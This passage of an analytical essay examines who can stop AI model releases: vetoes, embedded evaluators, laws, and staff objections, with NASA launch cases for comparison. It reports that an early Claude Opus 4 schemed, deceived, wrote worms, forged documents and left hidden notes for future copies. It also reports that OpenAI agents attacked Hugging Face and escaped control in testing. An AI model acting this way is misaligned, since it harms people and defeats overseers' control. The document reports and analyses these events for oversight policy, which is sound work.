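The other known dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified on video that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared the model to skip the safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then head of legal affairs, and found that his account did not match Altman's (KultureGeek, *OpenAI vs Elon Musk*). Her testimony was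 part of Musk's lawsuit, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the review.

The India test and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute were both about whether a model went to the board at all. A veto does little good if the people who want the release can decide that a review is unnecessary or go ahead without one. A company could make reviews harder to skip by designing its release system so that nobody can open a model to users until the reviewers have entered their approval.

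OpenAI's old board had an even greater power, to dismiss the chief executive. It used that power in November 2023, saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after employees and investors objected. McCauley later testified that many smaller incidents had made her doubt that she could trust what he told the board (Mekelburg and Poritz, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman under fire over management styles in OpenAI trial*). Directors may be unable to make such a decision last if they cannot win over the people they need to run the company.

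### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against deploying it internally or externally, because the model often schemed and deceived when doing so would help it reach its goal. Apollo saw the model try to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though these attempts would probably not have worked.

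Anthropic did not release that version. It had separately found that the early model too readily followed harmful instructions in its system prompt, and Apollo's tests had generally told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. Anthropic concluded that most of the behaviour Apollo saw was another form of the same fault. It changed the model, tested later versions itself and judged that it had largely fixed the problem. It published Apollo's advice in the system card and acknowledged that the released model might still be somewhat more prone to strategic deception than other current models.

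Apollo's lack of a veto may have made little difference to the early version, since Anthropic already knew that it needed repair. It mattered more for the final version, because Apollo could not insist on testing the repaired model before release. Readers had to rely largely on Anthropic's judgement that the fault Apollo had objected to was gone, although publication let them compare the warning with Anthropic's explanation. When Apollo tested Opus 4.6 nine months later, it again had no means of getting more time, and could only decline to give a formal assessment.

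### The agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company with the same access as employees. OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, the day California filed its lawsuit against the company, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The four organisations have different tasks:

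| Organisation | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; interviews only with employees OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only employees use |
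| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR has the most freedom within its task. It can set its own priorities, look at versions of the model from different points in the run, and read the records of misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI says it also plans a broader METR assessment of the monitors, but the two have not agreed on its scope. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results influence release decisions, so it would come closest to addressing whether OpenAI listens to its evaluators.

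Apollo's agreement contains the most detailed rules on publication. Apollo will report its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. If OpenAI removes confidential evidence, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that staff had switched off a monitor to finish a run on time. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo could not find it in the records, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

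Critics think these terms fall well short of employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they speak to. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

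OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. The company has good reasons to protect its model weights and its customers' data, but they do not explain why an assessor who can see unreleased models and source code is not allowed to talk freely to the people who wrote the code.

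None of the publicly described terms lets an assessor delay a training run or a release. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and he thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The assessors' independence could weaken over time, because an assessor that hopes to do a second assessment has a reason not to make the first too uncomfortable for OpenAI. But Apollo has a reputation for frankness to protect, and may lose more by approving a model that later does harm than by making OpenAI uncomfortable.

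Anthropic's equivalent began with Amodei's pledge in September, which promised evaluators more access than OpenAI's first agreements provide but did not give them a say in whether a model is released. METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what outsiders can achieve without such a say. The estimate gave critics an argument against the company's judgement of Mythos 5.2 but did not change that judgement.

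### Who can stop a release by law

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, test a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers against a model that is already available, but a developer needs no permit to release one, so an evaluator who objects the week before a launch cannot count on the Commission to intervene in time.

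Before release, the developer decides whether it has met the law's requirements. OpenAI promises, in a framework it wrote partly for the EU, not to deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The company makes that judgement itself and, according to Not For Private Gain, says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

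California's Senate Bill 53 works mainly through disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not require an independent audit or official approval before a release. Its whistleblower protections may help the state learn of a danger, but they don't let the whistleblower stop a release.

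The attorney general may be able to do more under older laws. In the suit against OpenAI, California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. The state is asking a judge to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Such an order could restrict training as well as releases and, unlike an adviser's recommendation, would be binding. But courts are slow, and the state filed the suit four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

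The fines on their own might have little effect. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. OpenAI takes in that much in about five minutes, based on annualised revenue of $40 billion. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants the company to give up profits from any misconduct.

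California's restructuring agreement with OpenAI gives the state a more direct way to supervise the company. OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with the attorney general's office, which can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's control or mission. These terms help the state protect the Safety and Security Committee's power to stop releases, but the committee must still decide to use that power.

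The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as part of meeting these commitments.

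Government testing of OpenAI's models has also relied on the company's consent, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute getting early access through voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in 2025 the US centre found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent and combined them with an attack on the AI model itself. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. The centre had early access to the agent but red-teamed the released system, so even a veto would have come too late unless the tests had begun sooner.

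A proposed US federal bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. In June 2026, Altman urged Congress to fund government testing but reject a requirement for approval before release, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep a pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), though they had no power to order a pause.

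In Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*, Rumman Chowdhury, who led an AI ethics team at Twitter until the company's new owner dissolved it, argues that voluntary commitments rarely survive a change of leadership and that outside checks need the force of law. She also thinks that safety teams have more effect inside the product organisation than in a separate policy department, which has to wait to be invited to important meetings. An outside body would also be separate from the product organisation, but a legal veto would let it act without an invitation.

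### Whether a veto attracts the wrong people

A company has much more reason to care who holds a veto than to mind a strict adviser it can ignore. If it can influence the appointment, it may look for someone agreeable. People who value their relationship with the company may also be more willing to take the post.

Suppose a company would appoint a strict adviser, who objects to 60% of flawed updates, if the post had no veto. If the post had a veto, the company would choose someone who objects to only 25%. The strict adviser would prevent more flawed releases as long as the company's leader acted on more than about 42% of that adviser's objections to flawed updates. Whether to add a veto therefore depends partly on who makes the appointment.

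Supporters can reply that someone other than the company should choose the veto holder. A regulator could appoint one from a list of qualified people, for a single long term, with a budget the company could not cut. A single term would remove the incentive to please the company to win reappointment. NASA gives some of its engineers a separate chain of command for a similar reason. Neither of the two bodies at AI companies fully meets this standard. The Trust's members choose their own successors, which keeps management out but also lets a like-minded group keep control. Most directors of OpenAI's Foundation also sit on the company's board.

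### How much an outsider can know

Outsiders also tend to know less than the people who built the model. After the attack on Hugging Face, two people from METR and one from another research organisation went to investigate at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first, and eventually six. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

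A veto in the hands of someone with poor information can do more harm than good. Return to the confident reviewer's estimate that 10 of every 1,000 updates are flawed. The company's own test passes 4 of those and about 940 sound ones. Suppose an outsider then reviews them independently:

| Outsider's access | Flaws detected | False alarms | Loss avoided | Gain forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 30% | 10% | 60 | 94 |
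| Close to an employee's | 60% | 5% | 120 | 47 |

With limited access, the outsider blocks so many sound updates that the veto does more harm than good, but better access makes the veto worthwhile. If the cautious reviewer is right and 100 of every 1,000 updates are flawed, a veto prevents a loss of 600 and forgoes a gain of about 86, even with limited access. The case for a veto is therefore strongest where flaws are common or very harmful, or where the outsider can see nearly everything that employees can.

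An outside evaluator's access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety and alignment employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, told the Safety and Security Committee that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts as before. OpenAI defended the decision, alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Whoever is right, an evaluator will learn less from employees who do not know what they may say. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that companies also largely control what the wider public learns about safety incidents.

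A limited veto would deal with some of the remaining objections. An outside evaluator could, for example, hold an update for 30 days by publishing its reasons, with confidential details removed. The company would have to use that time to answer the objection or give the evaluator the access needed to resolve it. After that, the chief executive could release the update, but only with a signed public explanation. A mistaken evaluator would delay a sound update by a month at most. For updates that could cause irreversible harm, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights, a temporary hold may not be enough, and supporters would want a regulator to make the final decision.

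## What became of staff objections at AI companies

All five views depend on objections reaching the person who decides. A leader cannot weigh a warning that managers below never passed on, and an outsider with a veto will not block a release over a danger nobody mentioned. A few objections at OpenAI and Anthropic are public in enough detail to show who raised them, what response they got and what happened next.

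### One week to test GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then about five months old. The company's leaders had already set the launch date, and the tests for catastrophic risks had to fit into a single week. Staff complained, according to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted in July 2024. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

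Staff expected the model to pass and complained only about the pace of testing. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed representative of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, thought a week was enough to complete them but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed". He said the team was rethinking its approach.

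He had anticipated the problem. In April he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to expect little time to analyse the results.

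The complaint about the party is weaker because OpenAI had a fallback and planned to launch one version or the other. The fallback also made bad news easier for the leaders to accept. But it was useful only if the tests clearly showed a problem. If the results had been ambiguous, OpenAI would have needed to test more, and the schedule left little time for that.

None of the people the Post quoted identified a danger that the tests had missed, so the case does not show that a longer test would have changed the decision. If a serious flaw was already very unlikely, one week of testing that found none may have been enough for this model. The objectors had a better argument about precedent, because a company that hurries the first test under its new rules may hurry later ones too. Held said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time for future tests. The following April, the Financial Times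 reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. OpenAI cited its updated framework in response.

Two former employees criticised the company under their own names. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. He had resigned in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his account is evidence about the company's habits but not about those tests.

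### The emails about monitoring

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, who saw the messages, reported this in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (New York Times, September 2026). According to the longer text that DT Next reprinted, executives told the employees that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

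This objection reached people with authority, though perhaps not the person accountable for releases. OpenAI employees told the Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the emails, because the reporters did not name the executives who answered them.

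OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model behind the attack because it had underestimated what the model could do. If the emails concerned the same kind of test, someone had given OpenAI a reason to monitor it anyway. Monitoring might not have prevented the attack, since responders who noticed suspicious activity by agents in June advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, so it has accepted much of what the two employees seem to have wanted.

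In the Times report, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, did not dispute that the exchange took place. He said that the company took concerns seriously, had internal channels for them and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit might affect how the newspaper tells the story, but it is a weak reason to doubt emails that its reporters read.

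Outsiders who reported security flaws had similar trouble, and they spoke on the record. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI that they could break into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. The report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who all responded. Neither case was an objection to a release, but if warnings get a faster response through friends than through the official route, employees without such friends are at a disadvantage.

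### Who would carry a warning now

In 2024 the Preparedness team's representative could go to the chief technology officer and get a fallback plan. It is less clear who at OpenAI would do that today. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI denied this, including in a statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

The newspaper has not withdrawn its report, though The Next Web acknowledged it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating it. Either way, separate leaders now handle areas such as cyber and biological risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

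Brockman defended the reorganisation as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. But a leader who works that closely with a model's developers may face the same schedule pressure. Staff with a worry that spans several areas, such as a model that is good at hacking and can also work alone for days, have no obvious person to take it to below the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

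### The dispute over unreleased models

By November 2026, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were objecting to a whole class of models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, because the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

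Some objectors think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through specialised products. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

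OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected to relying on internal use, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and cited its delay in training a recent model as an example. As Mills reported them, neither reply addressed the charge that executives were out of touch.

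People at the top of both OpenAI and Anthropic accept the general worry, so the dispute is not simply between staff and management. Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Outsiders can't tell whether these leaders act on the worry when a particular model is ready, because Mills does not connect the objections to a specific test, memo or release decision.

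Two dozen people is a large number for a leak, so the account is good evidence of a serious disagreement. It doesn't reliably show how many employees are on each side, because the sources are a small fraction of the staff at two big companies, some of them work elsewhere, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter.

Politicians reacted at once. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until next year, according to IBTimes UK.

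### The channels open to a dissenter

An OpenAI employee who cannot persuade colleagues can turn to the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI (2026) last revised in January. It treats a report of misconduct differently from a concern about AI safety:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy, including deliberate breaches of AI safety policies | Any good-faith concern that a model or product could cause harm, including gaps in testing or weak monitoring |
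| What the company tries to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
| Who handles it | Investigators, who collect documents and interview those involved | The Compliance team, with relevant experts |
| Where it can lead | Disciplinary action or changes to policy | Senior leadership, the SAG or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
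| Timing | Normally an update within 30 days | No stated deadline |

An evaluator who believes the SAG followed its rules but reached the wrong conclusion can raise a safety concern, even though there is no violation to report. But the Compliance team does not have to decide whether the evaluator is right. It may conclude that the company made a business or policy decision with the appropriate people involved, and end its review there. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and the policy does not require a release to wait for the outcome.

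This process is better at passing on information than at resolving disagreements. Before the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the Model Behavior team's suspicion that the model flattered users may never have reached the formal test results. Raising a safety concern through this process could have corrected that. The process might have helped less with the concern of the two employees who wrote about monitoring, because they had already told executives. Compliance could have taken their concern to the board's committee, but it could also have found that the right people knew about the problem and had made a decision.

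Since April 2024, OpenAI has run the Integrity Line, which lets employees report anonymously (OpenAI, 2026). Anonymity protects someone less if only three people know about a test. OpenAI also forbids retaliation, but AIWI, a whistleblower group, warns that internal policies do not usually give employees rights they can enforce in court. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than going outside, because if nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they would account for about nine in ten cases even if the risk were the same for everyone.

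Anthropic has three main channels for raising concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they are about the officer. Outside evaluators can apparently use this channel too, so an organisation such as Apollo could report a suspected breach even though it has no say over a release.

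Anthropic's anonymous channel is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. A researcher who thought a release was dangerous but complied with the policy would have to use another channel. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which left staff with one less promise to hold it to. Under the 2025 rules, the officer who received the reports was also one of the two people who approved releases, so he might have had to assess a complaint about his own decision.

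Employees can also report concerns to the authorities. OpenAI's policy allows them to do so without telling the company first, and lists California's attorney general as an example. His hotline takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues and of failures to comply with the state's Senate Bill 53. His office can also sue, as it did in November 2026. A report made a few days before a launch would probably come too late to affect the launch, however. Whistleblowers may ask for confidentiality, so the number of publicly known reports is a poor guide to how often employees use the hotline.

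Going to the press is riskier. OpenAI still forbids current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, which helps explain why many of the sources in these cases are anonymous. Staff in the European Union may have more protection. According to an appendix to the policy, EU law can protect a public disclosure if an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time, if there is imminent danger to the public, or if the employee reasonably fears retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The policy describes no similar protection for speaking to the press in the United States.

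Some AI staff had asked for that protection in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton and Kokotajlo, 2024). The signatories wanted an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They accepted that staff should try this first, but wanted employees to remain free to warn the public until it existed. OpenAI has since met part of the request, although its Compliance team decides whether a concern reaches the board's committee. The outside assessors who signed agreements in November come closest to an independent organisation, but not all employees can speak to them freely.

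*AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, February 2026) reported that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were quitting in protest or going public with their concerns. A resignation can draw attention to a warning, but it also leaves one fewer objector inside the company when it decides on the next release.

### How much the public cases can prove

The cases that become public are a biased sample. Objections seldom make news when the company accepts them, or when it overrules them and no harm results. The emails about monitoring attracted attention largely because an attack followed. Employees may have sent other warnings about harms that never happened.

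Suppose that two companies each receive 200 objections. One acts on 150 of them and the other on only 50. Harm follows a fifth of the objections they overrule. The public learns of half the overruled objections that end in harm, 5% of those that don't, and 2% of the objections that the company accepts:

| | More responsive company | Less responsive company |
|---|---|---|
| Objections accepted | 150 | 50 |
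| Overruled, and harm follows | 10 | 30 |
| Overruled, and no harm follows | 40 | 120 |
| Accepted objections the public learns of | 3 | 1 |
| Overruled objections the public learns of | 7 | 21 |

The first company accepts three-quarters of the objections it receives, but it overrules 70% of those that become public. For the second company, that share is 95%. Three or four public cases are too few to tell the two companies apart with confidence.

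According to its chair, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has also formally requested two delays, and the Times attributed the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Together, the cases show that objections have sometimes failed to change a decision and suggest that they have sometimes succeeded, but they do not establish how often either happens.

Researchers could get a better estimate by asking a random sample of staff whether they had objected to a release, what answer they received and what happened afterwards. They would have to include staff with no complaint and keep everyone's replies from their employer. They should also follow up on doubtful answers on both sides, which Anthropic did not do in its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6.

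The companies could also publish figures themselves. OpenAI's Compliance team tracks every concern that employees report to it, and the company keeps records of the SAG's decisions. It could publish how many safety concerns it received each year, how many reached the SAG or the board's committee, and how many changed a decision. To show whether the warnings were well founded, it would also have to report what happened after the releases that went ahead despite an objection.

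## What three spaceflight decisions show about dissent

AI companies publish little about the objections they overrule. NASA, the US space agency, has published far more, because it formally reviews each crewed launch and official investigators have questioned those involved after something went wrong. In 1986, 2006 and 2024, engineers and managers disagreed about a crewed flight when the evidence was inconclusive. The crew died in 1986 but came home safely in 2006 and 2024, so these cases are less one-sided than the AI cases, which mostly became public because harm followed.

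### Challenger: why the data looked inconclusive

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. At each joint between segments, a primary rubber O-ring and a backup kept hot gas from escaping. On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight soot had got past the primary O-ring in two joints.

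Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings and make them too slow to seal the joint. That evening their vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from both sides of the call.

NASA's managers asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers most opposed to the launch, to quantify the danger. He couldn't, and said he had been trying to get the data since October. Thiokol did have a bench test from the previous year. When metal plates moved apart as a joint would, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with them. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes. But nobody had repeated the test at the temperatures forecast for the launch.

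There was also evidence on the other side. Soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. An O-ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though in a test device and not a real joint. Thiokol had also cut pieces out of O-rings to simulate erosion, and the rings still sealed with more than twice the worst erosion seen in such a joint in flight.

### What the undamaged flights would have added

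The managers compared the temperatures of the flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage, but left out the flights without damage. The damaged flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission put the other flights back in:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

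Damage had occurred on all four of the coldest flights but on only 15% of the warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the seven damaged flights is about 1 in 300. The engineers therefore already had stronger evidence in NASA's records than they or the managers realised.

Evaluators can make the same mistake with an AI model if they read only the transcripts in which it misbehaved. If half of those came from long tasks, task length may seem irrelevant until someone checks the other transcripts and finds that few of them came from long tasks.

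In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the 23 earlier launches with usable records to estimate the risk. (The boosters from one other flight had sunk.) They used logistic regression, which fits a curve relating the chance of damage to temperature, and extended the curve to 31°F, the temperature at launch. They put the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 13% or more, and estimated that waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced this to about 2%. A teaching note from the University of Waterloo uses their paper to illustrate the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

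The 13% estimate is uncertain because the curve extends 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and the authors knew how the launch had ended. But the decision didn't require a precise figure. If waiting would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points, launching that morning made sense only if avoiding the delay was worth more than about a ninth of the shuttle and its crew. Nobody on the call worked this out. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), NASA resisted this kind of probabilistic analysis at the time.

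### How the engineers came to have to prove danger

NASA's managers objected to Lund's recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, said he was "appalled". Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. He said that with a 53°F limit, the shuttle might not fly until April.

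Yet Hardy also said he would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice, so in effect the contractor had a veto. Its managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without asking the engineers to vote. When they rejoined the call, they said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching.

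Before earlier flights, Thiokol had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified about that night. This reversed the burden of proof, which a safety case puts on whoever wants to go ahead. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, since five of the six held even on the fatal flight. The sixth leaked, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

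The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, in order to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol had a reason not to use its veto, as does an AI evaluator that hopes to be asked to do a second assessment.

The objection also never reached the people with authority over the launch. Boisjoly testified that he accepted management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. But when Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, that night about the weather in the booster recovery area, he did not mention the argument over the O-rings, which he considered settled at his own level. Marshall's director learned of Thiokol's concern early that evening and heard the next morning that it was settled, but he was outside the launch decision chain and did not pass this on. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not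 have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

A rule made in advance had also failed, because the person who set it could waive it. In July 1985, after a primary O-ring in another joint had failed to seal, Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", which required managers to address the problem before each flight. He then waived it for every flight up to Challenger's, and his superiors apparently did not know it existed. Five days before the launch, staff recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error.

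### STS-121: two recorded votes against a launch

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the external fuel tank struck its wing during launch. By June 2006, NASA was preparing Discovery for STS-121, the second flight since that accident. Engineers had removed two large foam ramps from the tank but not the smaller "ice-frost ramps" over 34 brackets. Foam from the smaller ramps could also break off and hit the shuttle.

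At the readiness review, NASA's chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, voted "no-go" because they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a propulsion engineering group drawn from three NASA centres also called the risk unacceptable and warned that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program". According to Spaceflight Now, engineers thought the ramps would shed pieces of at most 0.2 pounds (90 grams) but could not rule out larger ones.

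NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly. Managers had two reasons for keeping the old ramps. In a wind tunnel, a large piece of a redesigned ramp had blown off, while the old design lost only a little foam under similar conditions. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, also wanted to test the first change to the tank in flight before making another, as he explained in *NASA Clears Foam Debris Issue for Next Shuttle Flight*. If NASA had made both changes at once and foam had come off, engineers might have struggled to tell which change had caused it.

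The sides also disagreed about how to rate the risk. The objectors called it "probable/catastrophic". *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* (Harwood, 2006) explained that this rating covered the 17 flights the shuttle programme had left. If "probable" meant a 50% chance of at least one disaster over those flights, and the risk was the same every time, the risk on each flight would be about 4%. Someone could accept that figure and still reject the rating for one launch, especially if NASA redesigned the ramps soon afterwards. Griffin rejected the rating, and a joint estimate of the risk for this flight alone would have made it clearer how far he and the objectors differed.

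O'Connor and Scolese did not contest Griffin's decision. In a statement published by NASA (2006), they explained that they did not consider the foam a threat to the crew's safe return. If it damaged Discovery, the astronauts could stay on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. Both men wrote this reasoning by hand on the certificate of flight readiness, according to Harwood's *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (2006). Their argument depended on someone finding the damage in time, and on a rescue shuttle that would also have to launch with a foam-covered tank.

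They could object on the record without blocking the launch or pretending to agree with it. Griffin knew who opposed the launch and why, unlike the officials responsible for Challenger's launch. He was also the highest person at NASA the objectors could have appealed to.

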